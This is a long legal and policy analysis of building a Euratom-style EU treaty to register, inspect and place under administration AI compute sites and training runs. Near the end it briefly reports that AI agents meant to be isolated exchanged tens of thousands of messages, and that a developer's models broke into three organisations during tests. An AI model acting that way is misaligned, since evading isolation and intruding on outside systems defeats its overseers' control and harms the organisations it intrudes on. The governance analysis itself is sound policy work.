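New legislation could not simply abolish the AI Act's national security exclusion, because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU) makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. But governments cannot avoid EU law merely by invoking national security. In *Privacy International* (2020), the Court applied EU privacy law to a British rule that required telecommunications companies to give data to the intelligence services. An EU law could probably impose duties on a private data centre with some defence customers, but it could not authorise inspections of a ministry's own facility against the government's will.

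### Euratom's flexibility clause

Article 203 of the Euratom Treaty allows the Council to create a power that the treaty lacks if Euratom needs it to achieve one of its objectives. The Council must act unanimously on a Commission proposal, after consulting the European Parliament. It used the article in 2007, for example, to set up a fund for nuclear safety in countries outside the EU.

The Court has sometimes interpreted Euratom's powers broadly. In 2002 it held that the Community's power to protect people from radiation also covered the safety of nuclear plants, which the treaty's health chapter does not mention. Training an AI model lacks the obvious connection with radiation that plant safety has, even if a reactor supplies the electricity. Article 203 might support rules on AI that controls a nuclear plant, but it could not support inspecting ordinary data centres, even if all 27 governments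 wanted this.

### Article 352 and Opinion 2/94

The EU has its own flexibility clause, Article 352 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which can draw on wider objectives, including the internal market, security and scientific progress. The Council must again be unanimous, and the European Parliament must consent. Germany's government may vote in favour only after its parliament has passed a law approving the measure.

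The limit on the flexibility clause comes from Opinion 2/94, which the Court of Justice gave in 1996. The Council had asked whether the European Community could join the European Convention on Human Rights without changing its own treaties. The Court held that it could not, because the clause could not extend the Community's powers beyond the general framework of the treaty, or in effect amend the treaty without the proper procedure. Joining the Convention would have brought the Community into a separate international system, with consequences that the Court called constitutional.

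Merger control suggests that many Euratom-type powers over AI would not need a treaty change. In 1989, without changing the treaty, the Council used the predecessor of Article 352, together with an article on competition, to let the Commission block large mergers, inspect the companies involved and fine them up to 10% of turnover.

A law requiring large data centres to keep accounts of their compute and admit inspectors looks closer to merger control than to joining the Convention. The comparison with merger control weakens if the law also gives the EU ownership of chips or authority over military computing, because other treaty articles protect member states' powers in those fields.

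Article 352 TFEU is available only if no other article provides the necessary power, and a single government could block the proposal by voting against it. By contrast, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which introduced the AI Office's physical inspections, rests on Article 114 TFEU, the internal-market article. Under that article, the Council decides by qualified majority.

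### Revising the treaties

Ordinary treaty revision under Article 48 TEU could remove most of these doubts. Member states could use it to add a chapter on AI to the EU treaties. They could also use it to amend the Euratom Treaty, whose Article 106a applies the same procedure.

1. A government, Parliament or the Commission proposes an amendment.
2. The European Council, made up mainly of the national leaders, decides by simple majority whether to examine it.
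3. A convention of national parliamentarians, governments, members of the European Parliament and the Commission discusses the text. The European Council can skip this step for a smaller amendment if Parliament agrees.
4. A conference of governments settles the text by common accord.
5. Every member state ratifies it under its own constitution.

The main obstacle is ratification. Voters in France and the Netherlands rejected the EU's proposed constitution in 2005. Irish voters rejected the Treaty of Lisbon in 2008, then approved it in a second referendum. The treaty entered into force two years after its signature. Article 48 also contains a simplified procedure, but it cannot increase the EU's powers.

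### A separate treaty among willing states

Some member states could instead conclude their own treaty and ask EU institutions to carry out parts of it. The Court of Justice accepted this method in *Pringle v Government of Ireland* (2012).

During the euro crisis, the 17 countries then using the euro set up the European Stability Mechanism to lend to members in financial trouble. Their treaty gave the Commission and the European Central Bank tasks such as negotiating loan conditions and checking that borrowers met them. Thomas Pringle, an Irish member of parliament, argued that the countries could not use EU institutions in this way.

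The Court rejected his claim. Outside the EU's exclusive powers, member states may use a separate treaty to give the EU institutions tasks, provided the tasks do not change the essential character of the institutions' powers under the EU treaties. The participating states set their own voting rules and conditions for entry into force, so a government can stay out without stopping the others.

*Pringle* provides only limited support for an inspectorate. The Court noted that the Commission and the central bank had no power under the loan treaty to make decisions of their own. The Commission would be making such decisions if it placed a company under administration or shut down its chips. A cautious treaty would let the Commission inspect and report, while a new body or the participating governments imposed the sanctions. All the EU's governments had also agreed in 2011 that the institutions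 could be used under the loan treaty, and the judgment leaves it arguable whether a smaller group could use them without that agreement.

The AI Act is another obstacle to a separate treaty among member states. In *Pringle*, the Court confirmed that member states may not make an agreement among themselves that affects common EU rules or alters their scope, so a treaty could hardly set different conditions for selling models in the EU. It would have more room to regulate training before a model reaches the market, although opponents could argue that the Act deliberately leaves that stage unregulated to protect research.

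The treaty would also need to provide a court where a company could challenge its administrator. Article 273 TFEU lets member states take disputes with each other to the Court of Justice under a special agreement, but companies could not use this route. They would have to go to a national court or a new common one.

### How much discretion an agency could have

Governments might prefer a specialised agency to the Commission, but *Meroni v High Authority* (1958) limits the powers they could give one. The High Authority of the Coal and Steel Community had delegated the running of a scrap-metal fund to two bodies under Belgian private law. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the decision requiring it to pay into the fund, and the Court annulled that decision.

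Under the Meroni doctrine, an institution can delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use a court can check against objective criteria, but not wide discretion over policy, because that would transfer responsibility to a body not chosen under the treaties.

The Court applied the doctrine more flexibly to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) in *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014). A 2012 regulation let ESMA impose emergency bans on short selling, in which traders sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The United Kingdom argued that ESMA had too much discretion over when to impose a ban.

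The judges upheld the power because the regulation limited it closely. ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat to markets or financial stability, and only if national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult other bodies, and its measures were temporary. The judges also gave weight to the fact that ESMA, unlike the bodies in *Meroni*, was a public body created by EU law.

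Under these rulings, an AI agency could probably stop an unlicensed training run that exceeded a fixed limit. Its legal case would be weaker if it had to decide whether a new model was too dangerous for society, with no criteria except its own judgement.

Banking law shows how an EU agency could help regulate AI companies without taking the final decision itself. The EU's agency for failing banks draws up a plan for closing a bank, but the Commission must endorse it, and the Council also has a role in some cases. The Court held in 2024 that the Commission's endorsement gives such a plan its binding legal effect. An AI agency could likewise propose that a company lose its licence and leave the decision to the Commission. The present AI Office does not need this arrangement, because it is legally part of the Commission.

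### Which powers would need a new treaty

The EU clearly does not need a new treaty to inspect and fine companies that sell AI in the EU, because ordinary legislation already provides for this. Such legislation could probably also require data centres to register their chips and report large training runs, especially if different national rules were beginning to fragment the market.

The legal basis for training licences is less certain. The Commission already authorises many medicines before companies can sell them throughout the EU, but a training licence would be required at an earlier stage and might cover a model that nobody ever sells. Some lawyers would see this as preventing harm to the market, and others as security policy presented as market regulation. A similar disagreement arose in the ESMA case. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen, thought that Article 114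 could not support ESMA's emergency power and that the legislature should have used Article 352, but the judges disagreed.

The EU might not need a new treaty to put an AI company under an administrator either. The 2014 directive that allows temporary administrators for banks also rests on Article 114, although national authorities appoint them. If the Commission were to appoint the administrator itself, Article 352 would be a safer basis, but it requires unanimity in the Council.

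Common ownership of chips would almost certainly require treaty revision, because Article 345 TFEU leaves the system of property ownership to the member states. Compulsory inspection of military computing would almost certainly require treaty revision too. Lawyers could reasonably defend either Article 114 or Article 352 as the legal basis for inspecting a company that trains a model in Europe only for its own use, and the Court might not settle the matter until after the first inspection.

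## What a treaty for AI compute would have to contain

Nobody appears to have published a treaty for AI compute modelled on Euratom. The existing drafts borrow mostly from the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, all of which bind states. A treaty based on Euratom would bind companies directly, but it could reuse many of the thresholds, deadlines and definitions in those drafts.

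### The published proposals

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the American Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and each could veto its decisions. A technical body would keep a register of chips, monitor their use and approve medium-sized training runs. Each state would enforce the rules against its own companies.

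*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an earlier draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also treats the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents for binding rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an agency that would develop standards, carry out inspections and share the benefits of AI. The agency would harmonise the work of national regulators without replacing them.

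The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a "CERN for AI", a joint research centre named after the European physics laboratory. It would cost €30–35 billion over three years and give Europe its own AI laboratory, but no authority over other developers. It could, however, train the specialists an inspectorate would need.

Governments' proposals have so far been vaguer. In September 2026, twenty states including Germany, Finland and Ireland suggested exploring an institution that could set standards and "enable verification" (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). Germany's digital minister wants a body like the IAEA (Calea Europeană, *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*). Canada proposes a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release (Narcity, *Minister says he's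 working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). The proposal is based on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the financial system and makes recommendations. On 3 December, Canada's AI minister still would not confirm that the board would be set up (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026).

None of these proposals appears to let an international body take temporary charge of a company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also finds that the international proposals depend on tools, such as on-chip compute meters, that are not yet good enough for the purpose.

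### The controlled item and the threshold

Euratom controls listed materials that a laboratory can identify by their composition. A treaty on compute would need two thresholds, one for the size of site that must register and one for the size of training run that a developer must declare. The thresholds depend on each other because a small site can complete a large run if it has enough time. The table uses the same assumed sustained rate as before, 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip.

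| Chips | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

MIRI's draft sets low thresholds for both computing clusters and training runs. States would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and training above 10²² FLOP would need approval. National rules mostly use thresholds around 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. A low threshold allows a margin for error in judging which models are dangerous, but it covers universities and small companies that a higher one would spare.

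A European treaty could start with the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for training runs and require sites with 100 or more chips to register. A site just below that size would need eight years for a run at the threshold. But MIRI's draft uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an equally capable model would need 10²⁵ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, after two years, and 100 chips could train it in 320 days.

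The treaty would therefore need a quick way to lower its thresholds. The Council can already add fissile materials to Euratom's list by qualified majority. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the states would have to confirm it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a slower proposal by Miotti and Wasil, in which states would review the threshold at least once a year. The 30-day rule suits the pace of AI development better, but it could suddenly make a lawful run unlawful. Exempting runs that a developer has already declared would be fairer, but it would let some risky ones finish.

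The treaty would also have to define how to count operations. MIRI's draft converts them to a common 16-bit format or counts them in the format used, whichever gives the higher total, so an operator could not reduce the total by choosing a different number format. Further training of existing models would need a separate limit, because a developer could otherwise use large amounts of compute to keep training a model that predates the treaty. MIRI's draft sets this limit at 10²³ FLOP.

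### Declaring data centres and training runs

Under Euratom, operators describe a plant before nuclear material arrives and mostly need no permission. MIRI's draft treaty has wording that could be used for data centres. States would have 120 days to submit a register of each cluster's location, its chips and their serial numbers, and the connections between them, and would update it at least every 90 days. They would announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had overseen their destruction, so nobody could hide working chips by reporting them as scrap.

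The drafters would have to choose between requiring developers to give notice of training runs and requiring them to get permission. Notice is closer to Euratom's approach and delays companies less, but a developer that truthfully declared a dangerous run could go ahead with it. Euratom requires permission in one case, for the techniques used to reprocess spent fuel. A treaty on compute could similarly require notice above 10²⁵ FLOP and permission above 10²⁶.

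An authority that issues permits has to judge a model before it exists, and MIRI's researchers accept that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. The permit would therefore have to depend on things an inspector can check, such as tests at fixed points during training and the security of the weights.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* lists what a developer might attest to in a declaration: total training compute, model type, number of parameters, completed safety evaluations, and limits on where and how customers may use the model. MIRI's draft would also give inspectors supervised access to all the training code and data. The first list alone would protect trade secrets, but inspectors could not use it to rerun part of the training. According to Uuk, civil society groups asked EU leaders in November 2026 for the capacity to verify companies' claims about compute. A short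 declaration would make that difficult.

### Records

A compute treaty could keep Euratom's rule that records must "permit accounting" almost word for word. The records would be logs of which job ran on which chips, and saved states of the model from which inspectors could rerun samples of the training. Hourly copies of the weights of a 200-billion-parameter model, at 0.4 terabytes each, would take up about 134 terabytes over a two-week run (14 × 24 × 0.4). Rerunning a sample also requires other data from the training program, which can take up several times as much space. A company that can pay for 20,000 chips can afford the storage, but each extra copy of the weights increases the risk of theft.

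Euratom operators must tell their own government what they send the Commission. An AI developer might object if its government backs a competitor. The treaty could require the developer to tell the government only that it has filed a declaration.

### Inspectors' access to code, logs and staff

Article 81 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* gives inspectors access to places, data and people whose work involves nuclear material. In an AI company, the equivalent people would include the engineers who schedule jobs, write training code or guard the weights. An AI treaty would need more careful wording on data, because a company can store a European data centre's logs in California. The treaty should require companies to produce any logs they control, wherever those logs are stored.

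If a company refused entry, 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in the three days that Euratom allows for a court order. Inspectors would therefore often need Euratom's emergency order, which a judge reviews afterwards.

MIRI's draft treaty gives a state 24 hours to open a suspected site, but only after the United States and China have both agreed to the inspection. It also limits these inspections to 20 a year in any one country. Such limits would make sense between rivals that fear spying. Euratom has neither a veto nor a quota, and a treaty among EU states would lose much of its value if it added them.

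Euratom's safeguards chapter does not mention whistleblowers. MIRI's draft would forbid retaliation against them, cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent them from reporting violations, and offer them asylum. A European treaty should include at least the first two protections, since an employee may be the only person able to reveal a run on unregistered chips.

### Protecting trade secrets and weights

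Inspecting AI companies carries a risk of theft that inspecting uranium does not, because an inspector could leave with a model on a portable drive. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would examine sensitive data under supervision, with a record of what they opened, and could not take storage devices or data out of the building.

But a full log would show the company how inspectors test for violations, and the Commission can make a provider switch off such logging under its 2026 evaluation rules. The treaty could instead let the Court's registry keep an encrypted log, which a judge would open only if someone suspected a leak. Article 194 of the Euratom Treaty already requires officials to protect secrets and member states to prosecute breaches.

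### Sanctions, withdrawal of compute and allocation of chips

In addition to Euratom's four sanctions, the treaty would need a fine based on worldwide turnover, as under the AI Act, to deter developers that expect to profit from breaking the rules.

Losing special benefits could mean losing access to public computing centres. The EU has set up 19 "AI factories" that researchers and start-ups can use, according to Report.az's *Costa* (2026). The sanction would hurt a start-up but hardly affect a developer with its own chips.

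Withdrawing compute would mean switching chips off, which the EU could do without owning them. But one data centre may run both a secret training job and a hospital's software. A narrower order could slow the connections between servers. Training with the methods of 2025 needs much faster connections than inference, so this could make large training runs impractical while the data centre continued to serve customers. New training methods could remove this difference, so the authority would also need the power to shut down the whole site.

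A chip agency could buy and allocate chips, as Euratom's Supply Agency was meant to do with uranium, or only approve sales. Allocation would let it favour developers with good safety records. But Europe buys most of its AI chips from abroad, so the agency would control European demand but not supply. Approving sales is more realistic. Under MIRI's draft, chip sales between member states are approved by default and sales to outsiders are refused by default. A European agency could likewise approve sales within the EU by default and refuse deliveries to unregistered sites.

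### How many inspectors the treaty would need

The number of inspectors needed depends mainly on the number of sites. No complete count is available, but a rough estimate can start from the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten report worldwide. If 5% of them are in Europe, that is about one million chips. If 900,000 of these are in large data centres with 10,000 chips each, and 100,000 are in smaller ones with 200 each, Europe has 90 large sites and 500 small ones.

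Two inspectors visit each large site for three days every month, and each small site for one day a year. An inspector spends 100 days a year on site and the rest on travel, analysis and training.

- Large sites: 90 × 12 × 2 × 3 = 6,480 inspector-days, or 65 inspectors.
- Small sites: 500 × 2 = 1,000 inspector-days, or 10 inspectors.
- A monitoring centre with ten posts staffed day and night: 10 × 8,760 hours ÷ 1,600 working hours per person ≈ 55 people.
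- Analysts for 20 declared training runs a year, at 1.25 person-years each: 25 people.

The total is 155 inspectors, close to the 161 Euratom had in 2014. Lawyers, managers and software developers would add to it. A more frequent presence would require many more inspectors. American nuclear plants have two resident inspectors each, and doing the same at the 90 large sites would take 180 people instead of 65. Keeping one inspector at each of these sites day and night would take about 490.

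If each of the EU's seven planned AI "gigafactories" had 100,000 chips, they would raise the number of chips by 70% but require only about five more inspectors. The estimate doesn't include staff to search for hidden sites, and it assumes that sensors work well enough to monitor sites between visits.

Filling these posts may be harder than funding them. The Centre for Future Generations recommends that governments offer AI experts salaries close to those in industry. According to UA.News, Hungary has proposed putting external evaluators inside AI laboratories, and they would need similar skills.

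### A concealed training run

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips in an EU member state. It declares that all of them answer customers' queries but secretly uses 30% of them for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, without the permit it needs. The run would take:

10²⁶ ÷ (0.3 × 100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8.3 × 10⁶ seconds, or 96 days

On day 30 an engineer warns the authority, and inspectors find that the power use and job logs do not match the company's declaration. The Commission places the company under administration at once, using a version of Article 83 without the delays of 1990. If it had first told the company about its suspicions and given it time to prepare a defence, the company could have moved all its chips to the hidden run and finished in another 20 days.

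The administrators can see all documents and instruct staff, as the board at Lingen could. They could use these powers as follows.

1. **Preserve the logs.** They order staff to stop all automatic deletion, then copy the job records, access logs and power readings. They ask the electricity supplier for its own readings, which the company could not have altered.
2. **Stop the run.** They order engineers to pause the job and save one encrypted copy of the unfinished model. Without a copy, the main evidence might disappear when the chips shut down. The administrators and the Court would each hold part of the key.
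3. **Secure the weights.** They have staff list every stored copy, cancel the passwords and keys that give access to them, and block large transfers out of the data centre.
4. **Keep lawful services running.** They leave the managers in charge of ordinary business, because customers may depend on the other 70% of the chips.

While the board at Lingen had to improve the handling of containers, the administrators of an AI company would need engineers who have run large computing clusters, security specialists, someone who understands training code, and a lawyer. A dozen people might be enough. Most candidates with the right experience would have worked for the company or a competitor, so the authority would have to check for conflicts of interest.

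The administrators would also need cooperation from the few employees who control the system's master accounts. If these employees refused, the administrators could cut the power, but that would interrupt every customer's service and could destroy evidence. National police could secure the building but could not force a frightened or hostile engineer to explain how the system works.

The administrators would probably be too late to prevent all copying. A 400-gigabyte model takes a little over five minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If a copy had already reached another country, stopping the run would only prevent further training on the chips in Europe.

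Administration could also fail if a developer has a foreign parent company. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* recounts that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce sent Anthropic an export control directive about two of its models. The company said it had to suspend access for all non-US nationals, including those in the United States. Under such a directive, an American developer's subsidiary might break US law by giving a European administrator access to the weights, and its employees could face legal trouble whether they obeyed the directive or the administrator.

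The four-month limit would also be a problem. At Lingen the uranium was back under control before the administration began. In an AI case, the unfinished model would still exist when the administrators left, and the company could resume training. The treaty would need a separate power to order the deletion or secure storage of an unlawfully trained model. The order would have no end date, but a court would review it regularly.

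### Three Euratom rules that would be too slow

If the Commission took 97 days to install the administrators, as it did at Lingen, they would arrive on day 127, a month after the run had finished.

The treaty could let the Commission appoint an interim administrator within 24 hours if a run might finish before a hearing. The interim administrator could only pause the run, preserve evidence and secure the weights. The President of the Court would review the appointment afterwards, as with Euratom's emergency inspections, and would have three days to do so. The company would get a full hearing within two weeks.

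This change would take away the company's right to defend itself before anyone interferes with its business. A mistaken order that idled 100,000 chips for three days would cost €14.4 million, at an assumed rental price of €2 per chip per hour. Article 83 already calls for a legal procedure to protect interests that a sanction has harmed. A treaty on compute should state clearly that the authority must compensate a company for an unjustified order.

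The second problem is that an appeal suspends the sanction. At Lingen, this interrupted the administration for 62 days, long enough for the hidden run to complete almost two-thirds of its training. The treaty could keep pauses and protective orders in force during an appeal and suspend only irreversible measures, such as deleting the model. A company with a good case would then remain under sanction until the Court decided. The treaty could limit this harm by having interim orders expire after 30 days unless a judge renews them, but the Court would have to find technically competent judges or advisers quickly.

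The third obstacle is the home state's say over the appointment. In 1990 the Commission set a two-week deadline for agreeing on an administrator with Germany, which was willing to cooperate. A government that had invested in the developer might let such a deadline pass. Member states could instead approve a common list of administrators in advance, and the Commission would choose from it in an emergency. The home state could object to the choice afterwards but could not prevent the appointment.

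The home state's veto over the choice of administrator protects the state more than the company, but the company also benefits if its government insists on someone who knows local law and has no ties to a competitor. The treaty should therefore let the company challenge an administrator for bias, with the interim order staying in force during the challenge. If the company resisted, the Commission would still depend on national police.

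### One model for civil and military customers

Euratom's defence exemption begins when material is specially processed for defence. Suppose a laboratory trains a general model with 10²⁶ FLOP, sells it to companies, and then uses 10²⁴ FLOP to adapt a version for a defence ministry. A rule with Euratom's wording would work fairly well here. Inspectors could check the general training run, because only the adaptation, about 1% of the compute, would count as special processing for defence and be exempt.

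The rule would fail if the ministry ordered the general model and the laboratory later sold a version to civilians. The whole run could then count as defence work, and inspectors would have no access until the model was finished. A laboratory might seek a small defence contract to avoid inspection. Euratom's accounting method for mixed uranium would not solve this problem, because it lets operators treat a share of a mixture, such as 30%, as restricted, and nobody can divide a model's abilities between military and civilian use in that way.

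The drafters could exempt only models made exclusively for defence, which would discourage laboratories from using a defence contract to avoid inspection. But a laboratory can truthfully declare a model exclusively military and find civilian customers for it a year later. MIRI's draft provides for lighter checks at sensitive sites instead of exemptions, with more automatic monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. This leaves fewer places to hide a training run, but a defence ministry might not trust the sensors.

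A compromise would exempt chips set aside for defence in a separate part of the data centre. Inspectors could count the chips entering and leaving but could not see what they were computing. Before selling civilians a model trained there, the laboratory would have to declare how it had trained the model and let the authority test it. The count would reveal roughly how much military compute the state had at the site, and the military could still carry out a dangerous training run unseen. The treaty would also have to specify that chips shared between military and civilian work are not exempt. Otherwise a court might exclude all military uses from the treaty, as the Court of Justice did with the Euratom Treaty in the Jason case.

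### Chips and developers outside the EU

Even a well-drafted European treaty would cover little of the world's frontier compute. Europe has about 5% of global AI computing capacity and the United States about 75%, according to UA.News' *Dublin declaration on developing sovereign AI in the EU presented*, citing Deutsche Welle. The Centre for Future Generations also puts Europe's share at 5%. Both 5% figures are for Europe as a whole, so the EU's share may be smaller. Mistral is the only European developer that comes close to the leading laboratories.

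The treaty would apply mostly to European cloud providers, a few developers and the European data centres of American companies. It could stop someone from using those sites for a secret training run, but it would not cover a run in Texas, where a developer that disliked the rules could rent chips. The EU would also lose tax revenue and jobs with each move abroad, so governments would have a reason to keep the rules mild.

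The EU has some influence over foreign developers through its market. It could require a company that sells a model in Europe to prove how it trained the model, wherever the training took place. But this requirement would have no effect on a developer that does not want to sell in Europe, or whose government forbids it to. According to Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, in May 2026 Anthropic gave a select group of mostly American companies and agencies access to Claude Mythos, its most advanced cybersecurity model, and left out European banks and governments.

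The treaty could also allow the Dutch company ASML to export its lithography machines only to countries that track the chips they make. This would give Europe influence far beyond its 5%, but it would hurt a leading European company and invite retaliation from countries that sell Europe chips and AI services.

Even before a treaty exists, the contracts that fund the seven gigafactories could require registered chips and regular inspections. The Commission is mobilising around €30 billion for these sites, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. Private data centres built without this money would not be covered.

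### Agreements with states outside the treaty

The treaty would need agreements with other states, above all the United States, to cover the chips that matter most. Under the weakest form of agreement, the two sides would exchange information about chip sales and large training runs. Under a stronger one, each side would accept the other's inspections if they met common standards. A company with sites in Virginia and Frankfurt could then no longer hide a training run by splitting it between them.

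A state or territory that cannot join the treaty could accept inspections under a separate agreement. Taiwan, which is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. MIRI's draft suggests a similar arrangement for AI because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips.

Article 77(b) of the Euratom Treaty makes the Commission enforce the conditions that a foreign supplier attaches to nuclear material by agreement. Applied to AI chips, the same rule could harm Europe by obliging the Commission to enforce American limits on who may use them. The Decoder reports that when the US restricted access to Anthropic's models by nationality, the Commission warned that such measures must "not be discriminatory". A treaty on compute should therefore let the Council reject a supplier's condition that conflicts with EU law, even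 though the supplier might then refuse to deliver the chips.

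## Whether the conditions of 1957 hold for AI

By the end of 2026, Europe met few of the conditions that had made the Euratom Treaty acceptable. Of the three that mattered most in 1957, an outside supplier's demand for controls is partly present, fear of one member's programme is absent, and a larger bargain is available but unused. A treaty on AI compute is still possible, because a different motive could replace a missing one, but the motives visible in Europe today mostly favour building AI faster.

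### A supplier that cares where the chips are

The United States controls advanced AI chips about as firmly as it once controlled enriched uranium. American companies design most of them, and US export rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that left exports of AI chips to ten EU countries almost unrestricted but capped them for the other 17. The Commission objected to the division. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before exporters had to comply. In a joint statement of 21 August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. The United States said it would try to ease exports once those requirements were in place. At about $31,000 a chip, $40 billion would buy about 1.3 million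 chips, more than the one million or so that Europe may have now.

The American conditions are meant to keep chips away from China, and the White House's AI plan of July 2025 proposed exploring location checks on chips. The US government has not asked Europe to verify what companies train, and does not require such verification at home. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press and NDTV Profit reported that the companies joined voluntarily and that no court can enforce their promises.

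A government that lets its own developers regulate themselves is unlikely to want a European administrator giving orders to their subsidiaries, but it might welcome a European register of chips with location checks. The 17 countries that faced caps in 2025 would also have a reason to support a single register, because it could help them obtain chips on the same terms as France and Germany.

### No member state to fear

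European governments do not fear one another's AI programmes as France feared a German bomb. A report by Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, lists 59 leading models from the United States, 35 from China and two from Europe including the United Kingdom, according to Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*. Arthur Mensch, the head of France's Mistral, briefed the EU's leaders at their first AI summit, held in Dublin on 13 November 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*. The other governments seem to regard his company as an asset.

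They worry more about depending on foreign companies. According to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026), the summit's preparatory note lists outside suppliers of computing power, advanced models, semiconductors, cloud services and AI software.

The incidents of 2026 also raised fears of accidents at those companies. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the July attack on Hugging Face. It found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

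These incidents are a good argument for inspecting AI companies, but a weaker one for a treaty among European states, whose inspectors could not enter data centres abroad. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that sceptical members of the European Parliament raised a similar objection in September, pointing out that most leading developers are based elsewhere.

### A shortage that makes governments hurry

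Fear of scarcity is as strong as it was in 1957. Snabe says Europe has 12 to 18 months to speed up its use of AI if it wants to stay competitive. He proposes raising Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity from less than 5% to 15% by 2030. If world capacity doubled every year for four years, it would grow 16-fold, and Europe's would have to grow about 48-fold, or about 2.6-fold a year, to triple its share.

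Von der Leyen says Europe needs to invest €500 billion or more. Most of this money is not yet secured, according to Arab48's *قمة أوروبية تبحث تحديات الذكاء الاصطناعي واستثمارات بـ500 مليار يورو* (2026), citing Le Monde. The €30 billion planned for the gigafactories is 6% of €500 billion.

In 1957 Europeans accepted controls partly because the suppliers who could relieve the shortage demanded them. Today governments mainly want to relieve their shortage in AI by building their own capacity. Von der Leyen said in 2025 that "a European AI is crucial for our independence", according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. In November 2026 she called for innovations to reach hospitals, factories and farms "in months", according to IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026). The Commission had brought Snabe's report forward from March 2027 because AI was developing quickly.

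Licences and inspections look like delays from this point of view. Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, said after the Dublin summit that governments want safety but do not want to slow Europe down in a very intense economic competition. Calea Europeană's *Nicușor Dan, după primul summit în care liderii UE au discutat* also reports him saying that the leaders had not met to take decisions.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The deadline moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems such as those used in hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for those such as medical devices. These duties have little to do with frontier training, and the same amendment gave the AI Office its new power to enter premises. The postponement is therefore better evidence of a general wish to ease the burden on companies than of opposition to inspection.

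Snabe's recommendations are not yet Commission policy, and he chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which would benefit from the simpler rules he proposes. But the Commission's president welcomed the recommendations, and they include no inspectorate for compute.

### Companies with more to lose

There are few frontier AI developers, as there were few nuclear companies in 1957, but the AI companies have large businesses to protect. Strict controls would also affect many of their customers. According to The Brussels Times, 37% of EU businesses and 66% of Finnish businesses used AI in 2025. If an authority shut down a data centre by mistake, hospitals and manufacturers could complain to their governments the same day.

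Some developers have nevertheless asked for restraint. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI.

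Four days later, von der Leyen said the EU would convene AI laboratories to discuss how public authorities could help them pace the development of frontier AI (Stanciuc, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*, 2026). She also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026).

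An evaluator inside a laboratory would do some of the work of a Euratom inspector. But a company that invites an evaluator can withdraw the invitation, perhaps when the evaluator finds a problem. Developers might prefer a binding rule to a voluntary one if it also stopped their competitors from getting ahead. Accepting an administrator would go further than any of these commitments, and companies would probably lobby hard to keep the power to appoint one out of a treaty.

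### The EU budget as a larger bargain

The next long-term EU budget could give governments something to trade for agreement on AI control, as the Common Market did for Euratom in 1957. Arab48, citing Reuters, reports that a dispute between member states over competitiveness spending in the 2028–34 budget is holding up the gigafactories. The Council must agree on the budget unanimously, so any government can withhold its consent until it gets something in return.

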